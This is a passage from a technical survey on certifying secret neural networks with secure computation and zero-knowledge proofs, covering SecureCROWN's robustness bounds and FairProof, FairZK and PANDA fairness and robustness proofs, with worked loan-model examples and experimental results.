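The true minimum of the margin is 0.5, so even the bound of 0.25 is cautious. Because the bound can be lower than the true minimum, a negative bound proves nothing. If each feature may change by 1.2, the bound falls to −0.19, but the true minimum is 0.1 and no allowed change can alter the answer. At 1.3 the bound is −0.41, and the record (1.3, −1.3) is in fact rejected. The client sees a negative number in both cases and has to treat both as "unknown".

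A deeper network takes more backward passes. To draw the lines for a neuron in the fifth layer, CROWN needs the interval of the neuron's input, which it computes with a separate backward pass through the four layers below. The number of backward steps therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. To find the largest radius it can prove, CROWN repeats this whole computation at each step of a binary search. In the loan example, the search would end at about 1.11, while the true limit is 1.25.

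The two lines can have different slopes. Zhang and colleagues choose a lower line of slope 1 or 0 for each neuron, whichever leaves less area between the line and the curve. On large networks, this gave certified radii 19% to 26% larger than those from Fast-Lin, an older method with equal slopes. SecureCROWN nevertheless uses equal slopes, which avoids a further comparison for each neuron and allows one matrix of coefficients to be used for both the upper and lower bounds. This reduces the client's certified radius on some records, but not all. In the loan example, equal slopes give a bound of 0.25, while the adaptive rule gives 0.

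### Running the verifier on secret shares

The bank enters its weights, and the client enters the record, the radius and a vector with 1 for the predicted class and −1 for a rival. The client must therefore already know the prediction, for example from an earlier private inference. Each run returns the margin over one rival, so a full certificate for ten digit classes takes nine margins. The bounds on the hidden layers don't depend on the rival, so only the last backward pass would have to be repeated for each one.

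Both parties split their inputs into additive shares. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. The dealer prepares Beaver triples for this in advance, as in the earlier 7 × 6 example, but with matrices in place of single numbers. The remaining operations are comparison and division.

For comparisons, SecureCROWN uses function secret sharing, in which each party holds half of a hidden function rather than a hidden number. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a function written out as a table. A small example works modulo 10, where the digits 5 to 9 stand for −5 to −1.

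Suppose the parties hold shares of −2, stored as 8, and want to know its sign. The dealer has picked a random mask, 7, and given each party a share of it. The parties add the mask to the secret and reveal the result, 15, which wraps to 5. Neither of them knows the mask, so the 5 tells them nothing. The dealer knows the mask but not the secret, and has prepared a table with a 1 wherever removing the mask would leave a negative number:

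| Revealed value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dealer splits every entry into two shares and gives each party one table of random-looking numbers. Each party looks up entry 5 in its own table, and the two numbers are shares of 1, meaning "negative". Neither party learns the sign, but both can keep computing with it. Multiplying the secret by one minus the sign bit gives its ReLU.

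A table for 64-bit numbers would be too large to use, so real systems compress it into keys of about a kilobyte. A secure ReLU then takes two rounds of messages and about 65 bits of traffic. The classic method, which adds the shares bit by bit, takes about 64 rounds, according to Pentyala and colleagues.

CROWN's rule for the slope has three cases, depending on whether the interval is negative, positive or mixed. Testing for the cases and branching would be awkward under 2PC, and revealing which case applied would leak information about the model and the record. Song and colleagues replace the rule with one formula:

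$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ReLU}(u)}{\text{ReLU}(u) + \text{ReLU}(-l) + \epsilon_s}.$$

Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon_s$, which prevents division by zero, the interval from −1 to 3 gives 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. An interval from 1 to 3 gives 3/3 = 1, and one from −3 to −1 gives 0/3 = 0. A similar formula selects the upper or lower line during the backward pass. If $A$ is a neuron's coefficient after multiplication by its slope, the neuron contributes $-\text{ReLU}(-A)\cdot\text{ReLU}(-l)$ to the constant term of the lower bound. In the loan example, this contribution is 0 for the first neuron and −0.75 for the second, as before.

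Every ReLU in these formulas still needs a comparison. Between two layers of 256 neurons, one backward step applies ReLU to a matrix of 65,536 coefficients. But every entry goes through the same steps, so the parties can process the whole matrix in one batch and wait for each other only a few times.

For division, the parties compute a reciprocal with the Newton–Raphson method, which *CrypTen* (2021), an earlier framework for secure machine learning, also uses. The method starts with a guess $w$ for $1/d$, and each step replaces $w$ with $w(2 - dw)$. For $d = 4$ and a guess of 0.24, the next two values are 0.2496 and 0.2499994. Each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits, using only multiplication and subtraction. SecureCROWN takes its first guess from lookup tables, which give about 13 correct binary digits, and one step brings this to the 26 it stores.

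### Why small errors matter more than in ordinary inference

In ordinary private inference, a tiny numerical error changes the answer only when the scores of two classes are nearly tied, so neither class was clearly favored anyway. In verification, the same error can turn "unknown" into "proved". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if everything it declares robust is robust. CROWN's bounds are conservative, which preserves soundness, but an error that pushes a bound from just below zero to just above it can break soundness. A client who searches for the largest provable radius will end up where the bound is close to zero.

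Murray's counterexamples showed that rounding can do this in unencrypted tools too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an existing certifier calculated that the margin of a network with two tiny weights could not change, however far the input moved.

SecureCROWN stores numbers with 26 binary places, so each rounding error is at most about 0.000000015. Errors made near the output pass back through every earlier layer, and the slopes of one layer determine the intervals of the next. Song and colleagues prove that the total error grows linearly or quadratically with depth when the weights are small, but can grow exponentially when they are large. They expect normal training to keep the weights small enough, but do not rule out networks for which it fails.

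Their analysis also assumes that no number overflows. A product of two stored numbers has 52 binary places until the parties round it, so 64-bit arithmetic can only hold products between −2,048 and 2,048. A product of −3,000 would wrap around to 1,096. Bounds on deep networks can become very wide, so somebody would have to check each network for overflow.

The constant $\epsilon_s$ causes a different problem. With the default of 0.0001, the slope for the interval from −1 to 3 is 3/4.0001, slightly under 0.75. The upper line then reaches only 2.9999 at $z = 3$, where ReLU is 3, so it is no longer an upper bound. In the loan example, the reported margin would rise from 0.25 to about 0.25006, which is harmless. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error could change a verdict when the margin is very close to zero, and they leave a fix to future work.

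In exact arithmetic, replacing $\text{ReLU}(-l)$ with $\text{ReLU}(-l) + \epsilon_s$ in the formula for the constant term seems a simple repair. It raises the upper line just enough to pass through (3, 3) again, and adding a public constant takes no communication. Rounding error would still need a separate allowance. The client could require a margin above some small threshold, but a threshold proven to be large enough depends on the size of the weights, which the bank keeps secret.

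### Experiments

Song and colleagues tested eight fully connected ReLU networks, five for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. They took 100 random test images per network, kept those the network classified correctly, and let every pixel change by up to a given radius. The table shows the radius at which each network had both robust and unknown results. A size of 5 × 256 means five layers of 256 neurons.

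| Network | Average certified radius | Radius tested | Robust | Unknown | Traffic per run | Prepared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 0.0448 | 0.045 | 43 | 56 | 0.8 MB | 0.04 GB |
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.0304 | 0.030 | 44 | 50 | 1.9 MB | 0.1 GB |
| MNIST, 3 × 256 | 0.0159 | 0.015 | 49 | 51 | 32 MB | 1.6 GB |
| MNIST, 5 × 256 | 0.0149 | 0.015 | 50 | 50 | 113 MB | 5.7 GB |
| MNIST, 7 × 256 | 0.0132 | 0.015 | 30 | 69 | 239 MB | 11.9 GB |
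| CIFAR-10, 5 × 100 | 0.0021 | 0.002 | 24 | 21 | 86 MB | 4.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 100 | 0.0013 | 0.001 | 32 | 14 | 144 MB | 7.5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, 10 × 200 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 28 | 24 | 604 MB | 31.1 GB |

All of the more than 1,300 verdicts matched those of the unencrypted verifier, including those at larger and smaller radii. The bounds differed by less than one part in a million on the smallest network and by up to about 0.2% on the largest. The difference was greatest on the seven-layer MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, where it averaged 9%, but the verdict for every image there was "unknown" anyway.

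This is good evidence that the protocol works as intended on normal images, but weaker evidence that it avoids false certificates. A false certificate can arise only where the unencrypted verifier returns "unknown". That happened 873 times, but in 537 of those cases the radius was so large that no image passed, so a small error is unlikely to matter. Raising $\epsilon_s$ to 0.1, a thousand times the default, also changed no verdicts on the five-layer MNIST network.

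The CIFAR-10 certificates cover only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The average certified radii are all smaller than that, so a typical certificate covers no other 8-bit image. The unencrypted verifier gives the same result, so encryption isn't the cause. The bounds are loose on deep networks, and a network that wasn't trained for robustness may have little robustness to certify.

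One run took between 0.1 and 200.5 seconds on four processor threads. The three smallest MNIST models took at most 9.9 seconds under every network condition tested. The largest CIFAR-10 model took 151 seconds on a simulated local network and up to 200 seconds on a wide-area network with a 60-millisecond delay, so most of its time went into computation. Increasing the delay from 40 to 60 milliseconds added about 5% to the running time, while varying the bandwidth between 370 and 600 megabits per second changed it by less than 2%.

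Without encryption, Zhong and colleagues ran CROWN on the smallest MNIST network in 0.13 milliseconds, so privacy makes it about 800 times slower. Phoenix, however, needed about 15 minutes for a network of similar size, though its certificate measures distance differently and its time includes the prediction, so the gap is only a rough guide. Different hardware could also make the private computation faster. Pentyala and colleagues used the same kind of comparison on graphics processors to predict how strongly a secret drug binds to a protein. Each prediction took under 10 milliseconds, but the weights were public and there was no certificate.

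### The dealer, the bank and the network

The reported times leave out the dealer's work. For the largest network, the dealer took 71 seconds to prepare 31 GB of random data. Sending it over a 370-megabit connection would take about 11 minutes, several times longer than the run itself. Each run needs fresh data, although Song and colleagues describe this step as one-time. If the parties masked two records with the same random number, subtracting one revealed value from the other would give the difference between the records. A ten-step binary search would therefore use 310 GB.

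The dealer can prepare everything in advance because it only needs to know the number and size of the layers, which are public. A bank that wanted to hide them could add idle neurons, as Zhong and colleagues suggest for PANDA, but the larger network would take longer to verify.

The security proof assumes semi-honest parties. It shows that anything a party sees during the run could have been generated from that party's own input and output. The proof does not cover a malicious bank, which could turn a negative margin into a positive one by tampering with its last share, as in the earlier secret-sharing example.

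To estimate how much time and traffic protection against this would add, Song and colleagues ran the same verification of the 5 × 256 network in a general-purpose toolkit. Switching from semi-honest to malicious security raised the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. SecureCROWN needed only 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes, so a specialized version with malicious security could need far less of both than the toolkit's. Work on the components for such a version is progressing. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparison scheme that withstands malicious parties and builds on a design with keys half the usual size.

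Zhong and colleagues also object that nobody outside the protocol can check the result. A client who shows a regulator a margin of 0.25 cannot prove that it came from the bank. Zero-knowledge proofs of CROWN bounds solve this problem, but the bank must see the record to produce them.

SecureCROWN handles only fully connected ReLU networks. It could in principle support convolutional layers, which most image networks use, because they are linear, but it would treat each one as a full matrix. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values becomes a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns, or about 4.3 billion entries, even if the layer has only 36,864 distinct weights. For ResNet-18, Song and colleagues project terabytes of traffic. Sigmoid and tanh would need their own branch-free formulas, and attention layers are hard to verify even without encryption.

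### What the margin reveals about the model

The security proof guarantees that the client learns nothing beyond the output. But the output is a number with many digits, and the client chooses the radius in secret. As the radius shrinks, the intervals narrow until no neuron can switch on or off. The lines then coincide with the ReLU curves, and the lower bound becomes

$$f_y(x_0) - f_j(x_0) - r\,\|g\|_1,$$

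where $f_y$ and $f_j$ are the logits of the predicted class and the rival, $r$ is the radius, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute sensitivities of the margin to each feature. At a radius of zero, the client gets the exact difference between two logits, apart from rounding and the small effect of $\epsilon_s$.

In the loan example, both neurons stay on as long as the radius is below 0.5, and the bound is $2.5 - 2r$. A client who asks for radii of 0.1 and 0.2 gets bounds of 2.3 and 2.1, from which the client can work out that the margin at the record is 2.5 and that the sensitivities add up to 2. Repeating the query at (1.1, 0) and (1, 0.1) with radius 0.1 gives 2.3 and 2.5, so the client learns that only the second feature matters near this record. Enough such queries would let a client start to reconstruct the network.

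None of this violates the protocol, because a semi-honest party may enter any record and any radius, and the bank sees neither. Phoenix keeps its logits on the server to avoid this kind of leak, while SecureCROWN gives the client the difference between the logits of any two classes. Requiring a minimum radius would not help much, since the client in the example never went below 0.1. A client willing to cheat could learn even more, obtaining a single logit by entering a vector with one 1 instead of a 1 and a −1.

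The parties could instead run one more secure comparison and reveal only "robust" or "unknown". The client would learn much less per query, but could no longer see whether the margin was 2 or 0.00001. The parties would have to build any allowance for numerical error into the protocol before that comparison.

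## Zero-knowledge proofs that a secret model is fair: FairProof and FairZK

Zero-knowledge proofs let outsiders check a certificate, which SecureCROWN does not, but the bank has to see any record that the proof concerns.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify individual fairness for one customer at a time. The customer sends an unencrypted record and receives a decision, a number that measures fairness around that record, and a proof that both came from the committed weights. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) certifies the whole model instead. The bank proves once, to anyone who asks, an upper bound on the gap between two groups.

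FairProof also proves that each decision came from the committed model, so a customer knows that the bank did not use a different model for them. FairZK proves only the fairness bound, so the bank would need a separate proof for every query to show that its decisions come from the same model.

### Searching outward from one record

FairProof's certificate is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that everyone within $\varepsilon$ of the customer gets the same decision. This is the straight-line distance over all attributes except sensitive ones such as sex.

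The bank finds $\varepsilon$ with an existing algorithm, GeoCert. A ReLU network divides the space of possible records into regions with flat walls. Inside a region, each neuron is either always on or always off, so the network is a linear function there. GeoCert starts in the customer's region and lists its walls by distance. It crosses the nearest wall, adds the next region's walls to the list, and repeats. When the nearest wall left on the list is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the certificate.

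GeoCert finds the exact distance to each wall by solving a small optimization problem, which would take a lot of computation to prove. FairProof uses the distance to the infinite plane that contains the wall. For a plane $a^\top x = b$ and a record $x^*$, this is

$$d = \frac{|b - a^\top x^*|}{\|a\|_2}.$$

The loan network from the previous section shows the difference. It has hidden neurons $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the record is (1, 0). The lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$ are each 0.71 from the record and divide the plane into four regions. Where $z_1$ is off and $z_2$ is on, "approve" leads by $2.5 - (x_1 - x_2)$, so the decision boundary there lies on the line $x_1 - x_2 = 2.5$. FairProof reports 1.06, the distance from the record to that line.

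But the nearest point on the line, (1.75, −0.75), lies in another region, where the lead has a different formula. The nearest point on the real boundary is (1.25, −1.25), at a distance of 1.27. The shortcut therefore makes the bank understate how fair its model is. It can never cause an overstatement, because a plane is never farther away than a wall that forms part of that plane.

### Comparing men with women

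The bank runs the search once for each value of the sensitive attribute and reports the smallest distance. If sex is the only sensitive attribute, it searches once among men and once among women. Adding race with five categories would mean ten searches, one for each combination of sex and race.

The published algorithm seems to leave out a step here. Suppose a bank approves men who earn more than 20,000 and women who earn more than 60,000, and a man who earns 40,000 applies. The searches among men and among women each find a cutoff 20,000 away, so the algorithm would report a distance of 20,000. But FairProof's definition justifies no distance for this man, because the bank would reject a woman with the same income.

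The algorithm proves the decision for the customer's own record, but none of its listed steps checks that the decision stays the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. The formal security definition does require this, so the check may be missing only from the write-up. To add it, the bank would only have to prove one more prediction for every other value the attribute can take.

### What the bank proves and what it does outside the proof

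The bank runs the search itself on its own machines, without any cryptography. It then proves these facts about the walls and regions that the search visited:

- The first region contains the record and comes from the committed weights.
- The distance to each wall is correct.
- Each new region also comes from the committed weights, shares the crossed wall with the previous one, and differs from it in exactly one neuron being on or off.
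- The last wall is part of the decision boundary, and the earlier ones are not. On the boundary the two logits are equal, so the bank only has to compare them at one stored point on the wall.
- At every step, the chosen wall was the nearest on the list.

The bank also proves that it reported the smallest distance and that the decision is correct. To claim a larger $\varepsilon$, the bank would have to hide part of the boundary, misstate a distance or cross the walls in the wrong order, and each of these would make a check fail.

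Some of the work doesn't depend on the customer, so the bank does it before deployment. It lists all regions of the network and stores a point inside each region and on each wall. It can also prepare proofs that the regions match the committed weights, which made the remaining work per query up to 1.74 times faster.

The proof hides the weights but reveals how many walls the search crossed for each value of the sensitive attribute. The customer also knows the architecture and $\varepsilon$.

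### Why FairProof only works for tiny networks

Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers on three datasets. The sensitive attribute was sex in Adult and Default Credit, and in German Credit it was whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The times are averages over 100 test records on a desktop processor, without parallel computation.

| Dataset | Neurons in the hidden layers | Walls crossed | Proving time per query | Proving time moved to set-up |
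|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 40 | 4.9 min | 3.6 min |
| German Credit | 2 and 4 | 13 | 1.2 min | 0.7 min |
| Default Credit | 4 and 2 | 28 | 3.5 min | 2.3 min |
| Default Credit | 2 and 4 | 25 | 2.1 min | 1.1 min |
| Adult | 4 and 2 | 41 | 3.9 min | 1.7 min |
| Adult | 8 and 2 | 38 | 3.9 min | 1.3 min |

Customers can check a proof in seconds, and the proof for the faster German Credit network is only 43.5 kilobytes.

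The largest of these networks has ten hidden neurons and about 130 parameters. Each neuron can be on or off, so ten neurons allow up to 1,024 regions, 20 allow about a million, and 100 allow about $10^{30}$. The bank has to list every region during set-up. The number of parameters matters less than the number of neurons, but most parameters in a network this small are weights on the inputs, so limiting the neurons also limits the parameters.

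The search for a single customer visits far fewer regions, but that number can also be very large. In the experiments, the bank needed five to eight seconds of proving time per wall crossed. At six seconds per wall, a search that crossed 10,000 walls would take about 17 hours to prove. Zhong and colleagues could not get FairProof to finish a proof for a digit classifier with only 20 hidden neurons.

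For very large models, Yadav and colleagues suggest certifying only the final layers. That would shrink the search, but $\varepsilon$ would then measure distance between the outputs of a hidden layer. A regulator can debate whether 5 years of age should count as much as 10,000 of income, but would find it much harder to say what a difference of 0.3 in one hidden neuron means for two applicants.

### FairZK's bound on the gap between groups

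The obvious way to prove group fairness is to run the secret model on a test set, prove every prediction, and compare the approval rates. The proof gets longer with every record, and the result applies only to those records. FairZK avoids both problems by computing a bound from the weights and two summaries of the population:

- $\delta$ lists the difference between the two groups' averages for each feature.
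- $\Delta$ lists, for each feature, the farthest that anyone is from the average of their own group.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped sigmoid function. If $w$ is the list of weights, the gap between the two groups' average scores is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,|\langle w, \delta\rangle| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\langle |w|, \Delta\rangle.$$

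The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The factor 1/4 is the sigmoid's steepest slope. The part with $\delta$ measures how far apart the weights push the average members of the two groups. The part with $\Delta$ accounts for the sigmoid's curve, which can make the average of a group's scores differ from the score of its average member.

In an example with weights of 2 and 1 on two features that run from 0 to 1, the groups' averages differ by 0.1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Nobody is more than 0.6 from their group's average in the first feature or 0.5 in the second. The $\delta$ part is 0.25 · (2 · 0.1 + 1 · 0) = 0.05, and the $\Delta$ part is 0.5 · (2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.5) = 0.85. The bound is their sum, 0.90, and nearly all of it comes from variation within the groups. If the two groups were identical, the bound would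 still be 0.85.

For a deeper network, FairZK repeats the calculation layer by layer. Let $W_\ell$ be the weight matrix of layer $\ell$, $g_\ell$ a bound on the gap between the groups' average outputs, and $s_\ell$ a list of the largest deviations within a group. Then

$$g_\ell = L\,\|W_\ell\|_2\, g_{\ell-1} + 2L\,\|s_\ell\|_2, \qquad s_\ell = L\,|W_\ell|\, s_{\ell-1},$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for ReLU. The calculation starts from $g_0 = \|\delta\|_2$ and $s_1 = |W_1|\,\Delta$, and the value of $g$ for the last layer is the fairness score. Lower scores are better.

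### Proving the spectral norm

The quantity $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm of the matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. FairZK needs it because each layer can magnify the gap from the previous layer, and the spectral norm limits how much. Proving the norm takes most of the proving time.

The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. Computing eigenvalues inside a proof takes work proportional to the cube of the matrix's width. In FairZK, the bank instead computes all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors outside the proof, then proves they are correct. Checking them takes work proportional only to the square of the width, because the verifier can test a whole matrix equation at a few random points.

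The proof must also show that the eigenvectors are all at right angles to one another, because checking only that each eigenvalue is genuine would let a dishonest bank leave out the largest. Suppose $WW^\top$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so the true norm is 3. The bank could list the eigenvalue 1 twice, with the same eigenvector, and claim a norm of 1. A vector is not at right angles to itself, so this list fails the check and the bank has to include the 9. Both checks allow tiny errors because the proof works with rounded numbers.

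For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this took about a thousandth of the time estimated for a general-purpose proof library. The largest network tested had seven layers and 47 million parameters. One laptop core proved its fairness score in 343 seconds, and verification took 16 seconds. The proof was over a gigabyte. Zhang and colleagues attribute its size to a commitment scheme they chose for speed, and the bank could replace that scheme with a more compact one.

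### How loose the bound is

A gap between two average scores can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 doesn't rule out any possible gap. Zhang and colleagues report fairness scores for 18 models, and all the scores are above 1. They trained three versions of each model, and the table shows the versions with the largest and smallest measured gaps. Compas is a dataset of criminal defendants, with predictions of who will reoffend.

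| Model | Largest gap | Its fairness score | Smallest gap | Its fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.192 | 10.3 | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.102 | 11.7 | 0.021 | 8.80 |
| Compas, logistic regression | 0.232 | 8.08 | 0.019 | 1.18 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.138 | 98.4 | 0.007 | 54.8 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.087 | 2,022 | 0.014 | 301 |
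| Compas, neural network | 0.249 | 173 | 0.000 | 9.95 |

The bound is loose because it assumes that every feature simultaneously deviates as far as it can in the most harmful direction, and then assumes the same of every neuron in the next layer. The neural networks in the table have only two or three layers. For the network with 47 million parameters, the results list times and proof sizes but no fairness score.

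Zhang and colleagues call tight bounds an open problem and propose using the score for comparisons. A regulator could adjust it for network size or publish reference scores for public models with the same architecture. There is some support for this, since a smaller gap went with a lower score in all six sets of three models. But the size of the drop in score doesn't match the size of the drop in the gap well. Between two of the Adult networks, the gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007 while the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8. Zhang and colleagues also made the fairer versions with techniques inspired by the terms in the bound, so some of the agreement is built in.

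A bank could also lower its score without changing any decision. In the logistic regression example, if the bank divides both weights by ten and adjusts its approval cutoff to match, it approves the same people as before, but the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.09. In a deeper network, the bank could do this by scaling down the weights of the last layer.

FairZK bounds the gap between groups' average scores, which equals the gap in approval rates only if the bank approves each person at random with a probability equal to their score. Suppose the bank instead uses a fixed cutoff of 0.50, and everyone in one group scores 0.51 while everyone in the other scores 0.49. The average scores then differ by 0.02, but the approval rates differ by 100 percentage points. A regulator would therefore need a further argument before treating even a bound well below 1 as a limit on unequal approvals.

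### Fair training of decision trees

Another approach certifies how the bank trained the model. In *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023), Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues do this for decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of simple questions. During training, their algorithm limits how much the answer to each question can reveal about a sensitive attribute, measured by information gain.

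Suppose 50 men and 50 women reach a question. If it sends 25 men and 25 women down each branch, the branch a person takes doesn't reveal their sex, and the information gain is zero. If one branch gets 40 men and 10 women and the other 10 men and 40 women, the gain is about 0.28 bits. The bank proves that its tree stays within the limit at every question, without revealing the tree or the training data. The proof took less than two minutes on each of four datasets, including Adult and Default Credit.

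The evidence that limiting each question makes the whole tree fairer is experimental. The proof also can't show that the training data were real. *OATH* (2024), a paper on a different fairness proof, lists switching models after an audit and forging data as the attacks such certificates must withstand. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* also covers decision trees, and anyone can check its proofs without exchanging messages with the bank.

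### What a customer may conclude

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and sends her a FairProof certificate with $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The experiments rescale each feature by its standard deviation, so 0.8 means a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in one feature, or smaller differences in several. If the bank also proves the missing comparison between the sexes, she can conclude that the committed model would have rejected any man or woman within that distance of her.

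She can't conclude that the rejection was justified. For a rejected applicant, a larger $\varepsilon$ means that the application was further from approval, so the people a bank rejects by the widest margin get the strongest certificates. A small $\varepsilon$ isn't evidence of bias either, since any rule with a cutoff gives small values to applicants near the cutoff.

Certificates from many customers provide more information than a single certificate. Yadav and colleagues compared two versions of each network on 100 test records, one trained with a penalty on large weights and one without. The version without the penalty had lower values of $\varepsilon$, which they present as evidence that the certificate can be used to distinguish fair models from unfair ones. But they called that version unfair because earlier work had linked overfitting to unfairness. An overfitted network tends to have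 an irregular decision boundary that passes close to many people of either sex. The test therefore shows that $\varepsilon$ is sensitive to irregular boundaries, but not how well it detects unequal treatment of men and women.

The same applicant learns nothing about her own case from FairZK, because group fairness doesn't protect individuals. FairZK is better suited to a regulator, who could use a bound that holds for the whole model and doesn't depend on who applies for a certificate. But with scores like those in the table, the regulator can at most rank models of the same design, and only if the banks haven't rescaled their weights.

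FairProof therefore gives the more informative certificate, but for models far smaller than FairZK can handle. A bank with a network of ordinary size can't currently use either to state precisely how fair that network is.

### Who picks the metric and the statistics

As with Phoenix's thresholds, a bank that chooses the metric can improve its own certificates. With FairProof, it could measure income in thousands instead of tens of thousands, and the nearest person with a different decision would then be at least as far away as before. It could also leave "foreign worker" off the list of sensitive attributes. A foreigner and a citizen with otherwise identical records would then no longer count as the same, and $\varepsilon$ could again only stay the same or rise.

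By default, FairProof rescales all non-sensitive features and weights them equally, which does nothing about attributes such as postcode that can stand in for a sensitive one. But the customer knows which metric the proof uses, so a regulator could fix the metric in advance and tell customers to reject proofs that use any other.

FairZK's statistics are public in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from census reports. But loan applicants aren't a random sample of the country, so the gap between two groups of applicants may be larger or smaller than the gap in the census. $\Delta$ is also hard to take from a census because it is a maximum. Census reports usually give averages and ranges of income, and a single very rich applicant can exceed any $\Delta$ based on them. If the bank picks a $\Delta$ half the true one, the bound in the logistic regression example falls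 from 0.90 to 0.475, but the proof is still valid for the statistics the bank used.

FairZK also allows a third party to compute the statistics from a private dataset and prove that it did so correctly, which took 13.6 seconds for the Adult dataset. This keeps the bank from tuning its model to the data, but someone still has to vouch that the dataset is genuine and resembles the bank's applicants. If the applicants change later, the statistics no longer describe them. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* raises this problem for certificates based on a fixed dataset and measures fairness on live queries instead. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) still audits the model before deployment but generates the test data with a joint coin toss, so that neither the bank nor the auditor can choose it.

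Zhong and colleagues warn that model owners could present certificates selectively or let people infer more from them than the proofs support. A bank might compute $\varepsilon$ under twenty metrics and publish the most flattering result, or send certificates only to customers whose $\varepsilon$ is large. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the metric before the bank commits to its weights and require a certificate with every decision.

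## Zero-knowledge proofs that a secret model is robust: PANDA and Azkaban

FairProof is limited to tiny networks because it has to trace their exact regions. PANDA, from Zhong and colleagues, instead proves CROWN's linear bounds. CROWN's running time grows with the cube of the layer width and the square of the number of layers, which is steep but manageable, and PANDA produced proofs for networks with 2.9 million parameters.

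The bank and the verifier first agree on a record $x_0$, a radius $\varepsilon$ and the architecture of the network. The bank then proves that

$$f_j(x) - f_k(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is the predicted class and $j$ is a rival. One proof can cover several rivals. The record lies inside its own box, so a proof that covers every rival also shows, ties aside, that the committed model answers $k$ for this record.

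A box also suits individual fairness. If the bank measures age in units of 5 years and income in units of 10,000 and sets $\varepsilon = 1$, the proof covers everyone whose age differs by up to 5 years and whose income differs by up to 10,000. Phoenix's rounded region leaves out some of those people. To compare men with women, the bank could prove the same claim for two records that differ only in sex.

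### Checking bounds instead of searching for them

The bank runs CROWN on its own machines, using the scaled integers that the proof requires. It commits to the weights and to all of CROWN's intermediate values, including each neuron's interval, the two lines that bound each activation and the coefficients at every backward step. Then it proves that each intermediate value follows from the earlier ones.

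Most of the steps are matrix products, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. To check that $AB = C$, one can pick a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong $C$ almost never passes. PANDA uses a similar protocol that works on committed matrices.

Rounding needs its own proof. For example, converting from a scale of 100 to a scale of 10 turns 137 into 13. The bank shows that $10 \cdot 137 = 100 \cdot 13 + 70$ and that the remainder, 70, lies between 0 and 99. Only 13 satisfies both conditions.

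The proof can also skip some of the work of computing the lines that bound the activations. Suppose a tanh neuron has an input between −1 and 2. CROWN's upper line starts on the curve at −1 and touches it again at about 0.46. Finding that second point takes a series of increasingly accurate guesses. The proof can leave out this search because the verifier only needs to know that the line stays above the curve, not how the bank found it.

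A bank that wants the largest provable radius $\varepsilon$ can likewise run the whole binary search in the clear and prove only the last step.

### Four points on an S-shaped curve

To be a valid upper bound, a line must stay above the curve at every point in an interval, and testing a sample of points doesn't prove that it does so between them. Zhong and colleagues solve this with basic calculus. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope. S-shaped functions such as tanh and sigmoid are steepest at zero and flatten out on both sides, so they have any given slope at most twice, once on each side of zero. The bank therefore has to check only those points and the two ends.

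The line $0.64z$ is a candidate upper bound for tanh between −1 and 2. Tanh has the same slope, 0.64, at −0.693 and 0.693.

| | Left end | Left tangency | Right tangency | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | −1 | −0.693 | 0.693 | 2 |
| $\tanh(z)$ | −0.762 | −0.600 | 0.600 | 0.964 |
| $0.64z$ | −0.640 | −0.444 | 0.444 | 1.280 |
| $0.64z + 0.16$ | −0.480 | −0.284 | 0.604 | 1.440 |

The line $0.64z$ is above the curve at both ends but below it at 0.693, so it is not an upper bound. Raising it by 0.16 puts it above the curve at all four points. The smallest of the four gaps is then 0.004, and the gap can't be smaller anywhere else between −1 and 2.

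The bank keeps the line, the interval and the tangency points secret. It proves the values of tanh with a public lookup table and the slopes with a second one.

A tangency point can lie outside the interval, which complicates the check. Suppose the neuron's input lies between −1 and 0.2, and the line is $0.8z + 0.04$. At the right tangency point, 0.481, the line is at 0.425, below the curve at 0.447. This does no harm because the input never exceeds 0.2. But if the bank said so and skipped the check, the verifier would learn something about where the interval ends, and the interval depends on the secret weights. A large network has thousands of neurons, so such hints could add up.

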